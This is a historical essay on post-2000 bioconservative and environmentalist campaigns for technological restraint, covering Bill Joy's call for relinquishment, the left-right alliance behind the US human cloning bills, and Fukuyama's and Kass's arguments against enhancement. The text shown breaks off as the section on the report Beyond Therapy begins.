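# Bioconservative and environmentalist support for technological restraint after 2000

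## The 2000 call for relinquishment and the critics already at work

Bioconservatives oppose using biotechnology to enhance or redesign human beings. Some are religious and some secular, and they come from both the left and the right. After 2000 they campaigned for legal limits on human cloning and on genetic changes that children would inherit. Environmental and farm groups meanwhile sought limits on genetically modified crops, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) and, later, the release of engineered genes into wild species. These restraint campaigners never formed a single organisation, though some signed the same statements.

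In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that humanity should give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because it could end in extinction. He called this relinquishment. The restraint campaigners had causes older than Joy's essay and mostly kept to them, though they would seem natural allies for him and for the AI risk advocates, who argue that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or cause human extinction.

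### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had spent his career on software and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He now expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make an intelligent robot possible. He expected a robot that could build improved copies of itself to follow soon.

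The essay treats genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) as one problem because engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots could all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, any that escaped would keep multiplying. Joy also thought GNR would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of a small group or even one person. In the 20th century, nuclear bombs had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He feared that genetics could produce an engineered plague and that nanotechnology could produce what people in the field called grey goo, a runaway spread of self-copying machines that could destroy the living world.

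Joy considered other ways to avoid the danger and rejected them. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of tiny machines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that the shield might itself attack the biosphere. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale in laboratories, in companies and online, and Joy admitted that this would reduce privacy and commercial secrecy. Scientists would also need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues.

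Joy's essay gave little practical guidance to campaigners who wanted to pass a law or block a product. It proposes no bill and does not single out a line of research to stop first. Joy wrote that people would have to agree on what they wanted before they could know what to relinquish, and his immediate request was for more discussion, for instance alongside the Pugwash conferences on arms control.

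The closing pages of Joy's essay are warmer and less technical. He quoted the 19th-century writer Henry David Thoreau, for whom people are rich in proportion to the things they can afford to let alone, and added that there is a limit to material needs. He also took from the Dalai Lama's *Ethics for the New Millennium* the view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. These passages support his case for relinquishment. He had granted that GNR might cure most diseases and lengthen life, and giving up those benefits is a smaller loss if people need less than they suppose.

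Joy's essay contained much that an environmentalist could like. He questioned perpetual economic growth, recalled how mosquitoes became resistant to the pesticide DDT, and cited an editorial in which Amory and Hunter Lovins warned that genetic engineering adapts plants for economic rather than evolutionary success. Other passages could appeal to defenders of human nature. Joy thought that people who downloaded their minds into machines might lose their humanity, and that using engineering to divide humans into separate and unequal species would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests.

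Neither reader would have found quite their own case in Joy's essay, though. Joy thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took care, and he said his own worry about genetics was narrower than the debate over crops. The essay gives cloning a few sentences and doesn't discuss the moral standing of the embryo, on which many religious opponents of cloning would rest their case. Its argument depends on the danger of self-replication, without which it would express sympathies but give hardly any reason to halt anything.

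### The critics before Joy

Seventeen years earlier, the American activist Jeremy Rifkin had asked Congress to ban much of what Joy feared in genetics. The ban would have covered engineering of the human germline, the eggs, sperm and early embryos that pass genetic changes to later generations. Hilts (1983), in *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*, counted about 75 signers of Rifkin's resolution, most of them religious leaders. They included 22 Roman Catholic bishops, the presiding bishop of the Episcopal Church and Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian lobby. Christianity Today reported in *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) that Jim Wallis of the Christian group Sojourners also signed. The magazine said it knew of no other group so diverse that had united behind a specific piece of social legislation in the twentieth century.

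Rifkin's main argument was that there would be no logical place to stop. If doctors altered genes to prevent diabetes and sickle cell anaemia, why not short sight or left-handedness? He also compared the danger to nuclear war, and Christianity Today quoted his fear that tampering with the diversity of the human gene pool might end in extinction. Campaigners were therefore warning of extinction long before April 2000, though Rifkin's warning, unlike Joy's, did not depend on an engineered organism getting out of control.

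The replies to the resolution in 1983 already contained most of the later dispute over which means of restraint to use. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in biology, agreed with much of the resolution on technical grounds but opposed an absolute ban because it would condemn future children to diseases that medicine might prevent. He wanted a commission to monitor the science. The coalition behind the resolution was broad partly because its members had not agreed on what they opposed, and some were closer to Baltimore's position than to the text. Hilts reported that the Moral Majority's spokesman had no objection to curing Tay-Sachs disease or cancer by genetic engineering, while the president of the Southern Baptist Convention said that people should leave the whole area alone.

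Rifkin kept assembling such coalitions. In 1995 he helped to lead an appeal by religious leaders against patents on human genes and on animals. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) attributed the appeal's success partly to the ambiguity of some of its statements. Conservatives noticed the strain in these alliances when cloning became the issue. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Cloning Politics Makes for Strange Bedfellows* (1998) cited the theologian Ted Peters, who held that Rifkin treated nature as sacred, a view that neither Judaism nor Christianity accepts. Peters read scripture as telling people to subdue the Earth, with technology as one of the means.

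Secular critics had their own case by then. *Human Germline Gene Modification*, a 1999 article in the medical journal *The Lancet*, called for a prohibition without appealing to God or nature. It argued that the procedure was risky, because harm from an altered gene might not appear until the child had grown up or until a later generation, and unnecessary, because parents could already test a pregnancy through prenatal diagnosis. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, had already put the prohibition into international law, according to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*.

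Rifkin also campaigned on environmental grounds. Time's *The Most Hated Man in Science* described his Washington office, the Foundation on Economic Trends, whose three lawyers filed about six lawsuits a year. An early suit concerned "ice-minus" bacteria, from which Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at Berkeley, had removed a gene so that they would protect crops from frost. In 1983 Lindow had permission to test them on a small plot of potatoes, but Rifkin sued on the ground that officials had not properly considered the environmental effects. The courts agreed, and the test waited three years while federal agencies worked out rules for releasing engineered organisms. Rifkin had warned of disrupted rainfall, but the bacteria proved harmless in a 1987 field trial. He was wrong about the danger but still changed the law, and Time judged that he had forced the government to set up regulatory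 pathways even though he probably lost in court more often than he won.

Other groups came to new technology through farming. The ETC Group's *A Brief History* traces the group to a conversation about seeds in 1977. Under its earlier name, Rural Advancement Foundation International, it fought patent claims on the cell lines of Indigenous peoples and campaigned against "Terminator" seeds, whose engineered sterility would stop farmers from replanting their harvest. The group credits that campaign with a United Nations moratorium. It also says it began working on nanotechnology in the late 1990s. This is the group's own account, written well afterwards. If it is right, the group took up nanotechnology before Joy called for relinquishment in 2000, though he may have given it arguments.

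The other group of critics came to the issue through pollution. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. They included people from Greenpeace, a steelworkers' union and the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) prints in full, begins with damage already done, including cancers, birth defects, extinctions and the worldwide spread of toxic substances and nuclear materials. While Joy reasoned from a catastrophe that had not happened, these campaigners reasoned from the record of products that companies had sold as safe, and they expected new products to follow the same pattern.

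### What the campaigners wanted to stop, and how

Most of the later disputes depend on a few technical distinctions. In ordinary gene therapy, a doctor might add a healthy gene to the lung cells of someone with an inherited lung disease, an example given in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Inheritable Genetic Modification Basic Science*. The patient's children would not inherit the added gene. Germline modification changes an egg, a sperm or a very early embryo, so the change appears in the child and all later generations.

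To clone an individual, a scientist removes the nucleus, which holds most of the DNA, from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from that individual. An electric current or a chemical then starts the egg dividing, producing an embryo genetically almost identical to that individual. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a womb in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, a scientist studies the embryo or takes it apart for its stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by advisers to President George W. Bush, avoided both labels because each side in the debate found them slanted. It also identified a legal difficulty. A law against creating cloned embryos stops both uses, while a law against transferring them to a womb lets researchers create the embryos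 but in effect requires researchers to destroy them.

The same report illustrates the difference between a ban, a moratorium and regulation. Every member of the President's Council on Bioethics wanted Congress to ban reproductive cloning indefinitely. On research cloning, ten members wanted a four-year moratorium while the government reviewed the field, and seven preferred to let the work proceed under strict federal regulation. The council noted that Britain already took the regulatory approach, with a public authority that licensed research on cloned embryos up to fourteen days old. Relinquishment in Joy's sense would go further than all three, because scientists would stop even trying to learn how to clone a human being, and inspectors would check that others had stopped too.

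Whether a moratorium differs from a ban in practice depends on the condition for ending it. A panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded in September 2000 that inheritable modification of human beings would be unsafe and irresponsible "at this time", according to Religion News Service's *Report Warns on Ethical Dangers of Gene Modification* (2000). That wording left open the possibility of allowing it later. But the President's Council on Bioethics argued that nobody could ethically run the experiments needed to find out whether reproductive cloning is safe. If that is right, a moratorium "until it is safe" would never end.

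Nanotechnology covers two things that have little in common, and campaigners who asked for a halt to it had to decide which to talk about. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) broadly defines nanomaterials as thin coatings, tubes and particles with at least one dimension at the nanoscale. Companies were selling some of them by 2002. Molecular manufacturing is Drexler's hypothetical scheme for building products atom by atom, perhaps with machines that copy themselves. Joy's fears were about molecular manufacturing. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) records that experts at a British workshop that year wanted more study of whether nanoparticles harm health, while many participants thought self-copying "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible.

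Environmental groups usually put their demands in terms of the precautionary principle, which also comes in different versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the Rio Declaration of 1992 with the Wingspread statement. Under the weaker Rio text, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement calls for precautions without mentioning cost-effectiveness, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. If a sunscreen contained a new nanoparticle, a regulator following Rio could act before anyone had proved harm, while one following Wingspread would require the manufacturer to show that the particle is harmless. The Sierra Club's *Precautionary Principle* (2001) committed that large American conservation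 group to the burden-of-proof version. Critics object that the principle is too vague to guide anyone, or that it paralyses decisions.

Philosophers have tried to make precaution exact with a rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which looks timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gardiner to confine the rule to cases where nobody can estimate the odds reliably, the rejected options could end in something unacceptable, the threat is realistic, and people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum. Joy's essay fits this pattern fairly well. Extinction is the unacceptable outcome, and his use of Thoreau supports the condition about gains. The fit is weakest on whether the threat was realistic, because many specialists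 thought the threat from self-copying nanomachines was not.

### Testing for influence

Rifkin, the seed campaigners and the Wingspread group were all at work before April 2000, so their agreement with Joy does not show that he influenced them. Better evidence would be that they cited his essay, changed their demands after it appeared, or gave a reason they had not used before, most obviously self-replication. The ETC Group did use Joy's essay, and Joy endorsed a later book by the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

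A fair comparison of such different campaigns has to cover the same points for each: what its supporters wanted to stop and on what grounds; whether they sought a ban, a moratorium or regulation; what came of their efforts; how much they owed to Joy; and what they said about intelligent machines, the part of his warning that had frightened him into writing.

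## The left-right alliance against human cloning, 2001 to 2005

American conservatives and environmentalists have come closer to backing a single law on human cloning than on any other technology. Congress had argued about cloning since 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. The Senate turned down a ban in 1998. When opponents of cloning tried again in 2001, they had help from environmentalists, feminists and other supporters of abortion rights.

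### Two bills in the House

Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to outlaw human cloning for any purpose, including research. Under their bill, a scientist who made a cloned embryo would face ten years in prison and a $1 million penalty. The bill also banned imports of cloned embryos and products derived from them, as National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001) noted, so American doctors could not have imported treatments made from cloned embryos abroad.

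Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, offered a narrower bill. It would have punished people who used cloning technology "with the intent to initiate a pregnancy", according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute, but let scientists make cloned embryos for study. The American Society for Cell Biology reported that those scientists would have had to register with the Department of Health and Human Services.

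On 31 July 2001, the House rejected Greenwood's version by 249 votes to 178 and then passed Weldon's by 265 to 162, according to U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*. Two hundred Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents voted for the Weldon bill. They included Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who called himself a socialist, and Tom DeLay, the Republican whip.

Activists from both sides of the abortion dispute lobbied together for the bill, as Willing (2001) reported in *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning*, but its House majority did not depend on the left. The writer Wesley J. Smith, in the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*, counted 21 supporters of the bill whose voting records mostly favoured abortion rights. The bill would still have passed by 244 to 183 if all 21 had voted against it. In the Senate the two sides were nearly equal,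 and a few liberal Democrats could decide the outcome.

### The campaigners on the left

Richard Hayes, who had worked for the Sierra Club in the 1980s, and Marcy Darnovsky did much of the organising on the left. They ran a San Francisco network called the Exploratory Initiative on the New Human Genetic Technologies, which grew into the Center for Genetics and Society in nearby Oakland. In an appeal of January 2001, reprinted in GMWatch's *Now that food biotech looks increasingly dead* (2001), they warned that cloning and made-to-order babies would make a "genetic caste system" possible. They wrote that if activists could not stop this, they would lose everything else they were fighting for.

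Hayes wanted worldwide bans on reproductive cloning and germline modification, and regulation of other human genetic technologies, but he did not oppose biotechnology as such. He also supported abortion rights, and told National Journal that a woman's wish to end a pregnancy was clearly different from a wish to create a genetic duplicate of someone. The center's task was to give liberals a position they could hold without joining the anti-abortion movement.

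Friends of the Earth was the most active environmental group. In November 2001 the American company Advanced Cell Technology announced it had made the first cloned human embryos, though a prominent stem cell scientist, John Gearhart, judged the experiment a failure. Days later Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, joined conservatives in urging Senate staff to support a ban. *Environmentalists Stand with Conservatives on Cloning* (Pierce, 2001) quoted Bill Saunders of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby, who called the environmentalists' support "invaluable" because it made opponents of cloning harder to pigeonhole.

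By April 2002, anti-abortion groups such as the National Right to Life Committee were playing down their role so that environmentalists and others on the left could approach liberal senators, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). Three separate coalitions coordinated by e-mail and in small meetings: the anti-abortion groups, a conservative group led by the magazine editor William Kristol, and the left-of-centre groups. Hayes said the left-of-centre coalition had only a handful of lobbyists.

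### Rifkin's statement and the center's letter

Jeremy Rifkin, the veteran campaigner against genetic engineering, released a statement on 23 January 2002 supporting legislation against cloning human embryos, whether for research or for birth. In the Senate, that meant supporting the bill that Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, had introduced as the counterpart to the Weldon bill. The Foundation on Economic Trends' *Anti-Cloning Initiative* lists signers including the novelist Norman Mailer, the historian Howard Zinn and Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*. The environmentalists who signed included the writer Wendell Berry, the ecological economist Herman Daly, Paul Hawken, David Korten, Jerry Mander and Charles Margulis, who worked on Greenpeace's genetic engineering campaign.

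Counts of the signers range from 64 to 68. The foundation gives 64, and its list has 65 names including Rifkin's own. The list omits the sociologist Stanley Aronowitz and the physician Quentin Young, whom The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* identified as signers. Adding them makes 67, the figure Rifkin gave in The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, so 67 is probably the right number for the day of release. If so, the shorter list reflects later withdrawals.

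The Center for Genetics and Society sent senators a milder request on 19 March. Its *Open Letter to US Senate on Human Cloning* (2002) called for a ban on reproductive cloning but only a moratorium on research cloning. It also called for an international convention against dangerous uses of the new genetic technologies. The letter had 100 signers, not counting later additions, and eight of them, including Norsigian, had also signed Rifkin's statement. Hayes told Chris Mooney of The American Prospect that he had left out both Rifkin and Leon Kass, the chairman of President Bush's bioethics council, because they wanted research cloning banned outright.

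The center's letter attracted more prominent environmentalists than Rifkin's statement had. Its signers included Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth, the writer Bill McKibben, John Passacantando of Greenpeace USA, Randy Hayes of the Rainforest Action Network, John Knox of the Earth Island Institute and Michele Perrault, a vice-president of the Sierra Club. Carolyn Raffensperger, whose Science and Environmental Health Network promoted the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, also signed. But nearly all signed as individuals. The center marked endorsing organisations with an asterisk, and of these groups only Friends of the Earth has one.

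On 27 February, Friends of the Earth's *Senate Asked to Prevent Cloning by National Environmental Leaders* (2002) announced a separate letter from nine environmental leaders, who asked for the same ban and moratorium, along with a ban on inheritable genetic modification. Here too, not all the leaders signed on behalf of their organisations. Seven of the nine, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., gave their organisations' names for identification only.

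McKibben defended the alliance in a *New York Times* article, "Unlikely Allies Against Cloning". He argued that new technologies make new issues and new alliances possible, and that critics on the left who told environmentalists to get back to climate change were behaving like frightened border guards. He also conceded, as quoted in The American Prospect, that his position was "arguably closer to the stance of most conservative Republicans" than to that of most liberals. His own objection, which had little to do with embryos, was that cloning of any kind was a step towards genetic engineering and towards "leaving the natural world behind".

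### What each side feared

Anti-abortion groups wanted to protect the embryo, so they found the Greenwood approach hard to accept even as a first step. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee told National Journal that its purpose was to oppose the embryo's destruction. Richard Doerflinger, who spoke for the Catholic bishops, argued that a law taking the Greenwood approach would amount to a government order to kill cloned embryos.

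In *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*, Weiss (2002) noticed that the environmentalists' list of concerns did not include the welfare of embryos. The left was more worried about women, commerce and inequality. Rifkin's signers feared that a market in human eggs for cloning would tempt women into hormone treatment and surgery that could damage their health. Norsigian thought scientists could develop the technology only through "mass experimentation on women and children". Rifkin's signers were also dismayed that companies had patented cloned human embryos as inventions.

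Their larger fear was commercial eugenics, in which companies would sell parents the means to choose their children's traits. Rifkin argued in The Nation that cloning turns a child into a product made to specification. Hayes's group worried that rich parents would buy genetic advantages and make inequality hereditary. Kristol's conservative coalition shared that worry, so the two camps' reasons overlapped more than the abortion dispute suggests.

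In January 2002, Blackwelder made an environmental case to senators, testifying that cloning and germline modification violated two principles of conservation, respect for nature and precaution (Blackwelder 2002, *Cloning*). To show what happens when people ignore precaution, he listed past mistakes: PCBs in the Hudson River, dams that destroyed salmon runs, and StarLink corn, a genetically modified variety approved only for animal feed that had turned up in human food.

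Rifkin tried to combine these reasons into one, arguing that both camps believed in the intrinsic value of life while their opponents measured it by its usefulness. He and Kristol made the same argument in a joint article for the *Los Angeles Times*. *Anti-Cloning Disinformation?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, which was hostile to both men, answered that supporters of research cloning also believed in the intrinsic value of human life and wanted to relieve illness and prevent death. The reply has some force, since anti-abortion campaigners believed the embryo had this value and most of Rifkin's fellow signers did not.

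The left's reasons were also a weaker basis for stopping research cloning than the anti-abortion ones. If destroying an embryo is wrong, research cloning is wrong whatever comes of it, whereas Congress could address the danger of designer babies by prohibiting them directly. Weiss also pointed out that cloning and genetic enhancement are different technologies. The center's signers replied that more cloned embryos would increase the risk of someone bringing one to birth. Smith added that cloning would give researchers many identical embryos on which to practise genetic changes. To address the risk of a cloned birth, Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that a committee track every embryo from creation to destruction.

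The objection about eggs depended on the state of the science. *Reason* quoted the Princeton biologist Lee Silver, who expected researchers to one day use the right proteins to turn a patient's skin cells into stem cells, removing the need for eggs. Silver was roughly right, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning* now states that techniques for making such cells from ordinary body cells have supplanted research cloning. That counts against the prediction that medicine would need millions of eggs, but bears out the center's 2002 claim that scientists might find an alternative during a moratorium.

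### Regrets and withdrawals

Several of Rifkin's signers changed their minds within weeks. A reporter from *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine that favoured research cloning, telephoned them. Norsigian regretted "having let my name be signed" to the statement. Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing because he had not really known the issues. Michael Lerner, the editor of the Jewish magazine *Tikkun*, admitted that he had endorsed more than he believed. Aronowitz could not remember signing but blamed haste and a hundred e-mails a day. Young had misread the statement and later signed a petition defending research cloning.

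Despite her regret, Norsigian had not come to accept research cloning. In August 2001 she had called for a ban on reproductive cloning and a five-year moratorium on research cloning. In March 2002 she, Lerner and the sociologist Todd Gitlin signed the center's letter, which asked for much the same. They seem to have signed Rifkin's statement because it expressed their fears about eugenics and the trade in eggs, without noticing that it would criminalize a class of medical research.

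The center lost signers too. Michael Walzer, an editor of the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, said he had known what he was signing but now thought the letter came too close to Brownback's position. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew because anti-abortion groups had used the letter for their own purposes and, in his view, changed its political meaning. The National Right to Life Committee was then running advertisements that exaggerated environmentalist support for Brownback's bill, claiming the backing of "a broad coalition of environmental organizations". The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the League of Conservation Voters took no position on cloning. A spokesman for the League told Mooney that the issue did not fit its work on the 2002 elections and clean energy.

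*The American Prospect* also complained that the center had not said when its moratorium should end, which made it hard to tell from a ban. The letter describes the moratorium as time to investigate alternatives, inform the public and set up a regulator, but it gives no end date and no test for deciding when those tasks were complete. Friends of the Earth was more exact, giving four conditions for lifting the halt that Congress could have met in a single act: a ban on reproductive cloning, severe criminal penalties for it, controls on the export of cloned embryos, and federal oversight of the laboratories.

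Even clear conditions might not have been enough. Weiss recalled a rule from the 1970s that allowed federal funding of embryo research once a special ethics board approved it. The government never set up the board, so the condition became a ban in practice.

### Deadlock in the Senate and at the United Nations

Almost every senator would have voted for a ban on reproductive cloning alone, and Weiss thought Congress would almost certainly have passed one that year. But each side tied the issue to research cloning. Brownback and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, wanted to ban both. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, wanted to ban reproductive cloning but allow research cloning, and they won over some Republicans who opposed abortion, such as Orrin Hatch of Utah.

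The research side had the stronger lobby. Its Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research had about 70 members, including companies, universities and patients' associations, and could call on film stars and about 40 Nobel laureates. Zell Miller, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said he supported Kennedy's bill because his son had diabetes and his mother had suffered from Alzheimer's disease. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader who controlled the Senate's timetable, thought cloning research too promising to give up. In May 2002 The Providence Phoenix reported that the 100 senators were evenly divided, which left both bills well short of the 60 votes needed to end a debate. Neither came to a vote on passage. In *How One Clone Leads to Another* (The New York Times, 2003), Kass wrote that the failure cast grave doubt on the country's ability to govern biotechnology.

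The House passed the full ban again in 2003, by 241 votes to 155, but the Senate again did not approve it. In 2007 House Democrats introduced their own bill, the Human Cloning Prohibition Act, which would have banned reproductive cloning but left research cloning legal. It failed by 204 votes to 213. ProPublica's *House Vote 439* shows that 182 Republicans voted against it. Most Republicans opposed the bill because it did not also ban research cloning.

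Governments at the United Nations divided in the same way. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it cover research cloning too, and the General Assembly eventually gave up on a treaty. On 8 March 2005 it adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It is not legally binding, and a government that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can read this wording as allowing it. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to allow research cloning.

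The United States still has no federal law against human reproductive cloning, though several states and dozens of other countries prohibit it. In the late 1990s the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over attempts to clone a child. Charo relied on that claim in 2002 to argue that the campaigners had exaggerated the lack of controls. Friends of the Earth replied that most commentators expected the claim to fail in court, and that Charo had told a reporter a year earlier that the law was "clear as mud".

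### Joy and intelligent machines

The two petitions, Blackwelder's testimony and the letter from the nine environmental leaders do not mention Bill Joy or artificial intelligence. The main demands also predate Joy's essay of April 2000. In July 1999, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Human Rights asked Congress to outlaw human cloning and germline modification. Hayes's network circulated a statement against germline modification in February 2000, and nearly 250 people signed it. McKibben signed an open letter dated 16 February 2000, which may be the same statement. Friends of the Earth's *What Others are Saying About Cloning and Inheritable Genetic Modification* quotes the letter.

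Blackwelder did use an argument that resembles Joy's. He warned Senate staff of "biological pollution", which differs from chemical pollution because it replicates. But his examples were starlings and zebra mussels, and environmentalists already knew about invasive species without reading Joy. The comparison also fits human beings poorly, since a cloned or altered child would pass on genes no faster than anyone else.

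Some people close to the campaign knew Joy's essay. The Turning Point Project, a coalition of more than 50 non-profit groups, bought a full page in the *New York Times* in August 2000 to warn of new technologies "from eugenics to robotics", as Reason's *Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again* reported. Bruns, in *Alarms about techno utopianism*, quoted the project's passage on nanotechnology, which cites Joy's fear of escaping self-replicating machines and calls him one of the few major scientists to be openly critical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading AI risk advocate, described the project in *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again* (2000) as apparently the first anti-technology organisation to oppose genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence together.

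In February 2001 the Turning Point Project helped hold a conference on technology and globalisation in New York, where Rifkin, Mander and Richard Hayes spoke. Computers came up often, according to *Reason*'s "Rebels Against the Future", another hostile account. Mander objected that the internet was concentrating corporate power. Chet Bowers, who taught environmental studies in Oregon, said that computers weaken people's understanding of nature and of other cultures, and condemned the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea that people might download their minds into machines. In the remarks *Reason* reported, nobody warned that a machine might escape human control. Hayes's demands there covered only human genetics.

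The cloning bills before the Senate did not cover computers, so the campaigners had a practical reason to leave them out when they later wrote to senators. Friends of the Earth came closest to the subject in its collection of quotations from supporters of cloning, which quoted Brigitte Boisselier of Clonaid, a company that hoped to clone people. She expected that in 20 or 30 years people might store their memories in a computer and then move them into a new body.

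## Fukuyama, Kass and the conservative case against human enhancement

The opponents of cloning had worked for the same law without agreeing on why human beings should stay as they are. Two members of President Bush's bioethics council tried to give a reason that did not depend on the moral standing of the embryo. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, appealed to human rights, which he thought rested on a shared human nature. Leon Kass, the physician and biochemist who chaired the council, asked what enhancement would do to people even if it worked and everyone could afford it. Their concerns extended beyond cloning to include mood-lifting drugs, embryo selection and much longer lives.

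### Fukuyama's argument from human nature

Fukuyama came to biotechnology from political theory. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he argued that liberal democracy satisfies human beings better than any rival system. He acknowledged in a 1999 essay that a technology that changed human beings could overturn that conclusion. He had also led a study group in Washington on how new technologies in computing and biology affect politics. In *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker from about the beginning of 2025, he said he had expected biotechnology to matter more. The internet then proved much more disruptive than he had imagined.

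Fukuyama's argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) begins with the claim that nobody can say what rights people have without some idea of what is good for them, which depends on what people are like. Philosophers since David Hume have objected that facts about nature do not establish what anyone ought to do. Fukuyama replied that people constantly move from such facts to what they ought to do, through emotions that are part of their nature. They fear violent death, for instance, and derive a right to life from that fear. He thought that philosophers who claimed to do without human nature relied on it anyway, as John Rawls did in *A Theory of Justice* when he drew on observations about how readily people return favours.

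Fukuyama's next premise is that human nature has a genetic basis. He defined it as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that arise from genes rather than environment. He meant "typical" statistically. Human height varies along a bell curve, for example, but the species still has a characteristic height. To explain why such a varied species deserves equal respect, he imagined stripping away everything accidental about a person, such as wealth, looks and skin colour. He called what remains Factor X. It is the combination of reason, language, moral choice, sociability, emotion and consciousness, rather than any one of them. He believed every human being has a genetic endowment that allows them to become a whole person in this sense.

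If that is right, engineering could divide what people now share. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* describes the extreme case, a society that breeds a lower caste to serve. Fukuyama told Walker that he thought this unlikely, but he expected elites, already distinct in education and status, to begin separating themselves genetically too. He thought people would then call for different classes of rights, and he saw no way for liberal democracy to survive this because it presupposes human equality.

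Two examples that Fukuyama discussed create problems for his argument. He said that poor people in the Middle Ages were shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats because they ate badly, and that the visible difference strengthened belief in political rank. This supports his fear about rank, but poor food caused much of the difference, so a society can develop the dangerous kind of inequality without genetic modification. Walker also asked whether Neanderthals would have had rights. Fukuyama admitted that this was "a real problem" and said they should have protection from suffering, though perhaps not the vote, much as children do not vote. This answer assigns rights by ability. If abilities determine rights, membership of the human species matters less than his argument requires.

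Fukuyama also thought that most Asian cultures have nothing like Factor X, because their traditions draw no sharp line between human and non-human, so he expected people there to have fewer inhibitions about biotechnology. If he was right, the belief that human beings have a special dignity may come more from a religious inheritance than from shared human nature, and it would be harder to defend to people without that inheritance.

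### A regulator with power to forbid

Fukuyama's last premise is that governments can control technology, and so should decide which uses help people to flourish and which threaten their dignity. He answered those who thought control hopeless by pointing to the rules on nuclear weapons, human experiments and the sale of organs. He also observed that every country outlaws murder and still has murders, but nobody gives up on the law for that reason.

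Fukuyama wanted an outright ban on reproductive cloning. For most other techniques he proposed a new agency with authority over both private and publicly funded work. The Food and Drug Administration judges whether a treatment is safe and effective, and a way of choosing a child's temperament might meet both standards. The new agency would also consider ethical and social effects, and would steer research towards therapy and restrict enhancement.

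Separating therapy from enhancement requires officials to tell illness from health. Fukuyama granted that this line is hard to draw but argued that regulators routinely draw it. For example, a doctor may prescribe the stimulant Ritalin for an attention disorder, but a healthy student who buys it to study longer breaks the law. He also acknowledged that too many rules would raise prices and discourage invention, and that national rules would eventually need international agreement because a company could move its work abroad.

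In *Beyond Bioethics* (2006), Fukuyama and Franco Furger set out a detailed plan to ban reproductive cloning, germline modification and patents on human embryos, and to have a new agency license research cloning and the genetic testing of embryos. Congress never created the agency. The plan was much milder than Joy's relinquishment, which would have limited the pursuit of knowledge itself. Fukuyama was willing to let scientists learn how to do most things, provided that a public authority decided how clinics could use the knowledge.

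### Beyond Therapy

Kass had been writing against the manufacture of human life since the early 1970s. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay on cloning, he treated disgust as evidence of something people know but cannot fully put into words. The council's report *Beyond Therapy* (2003), which he oversaw, is an attempt to put that knowledge into words. It has a chapter on each of four desires: for better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls.

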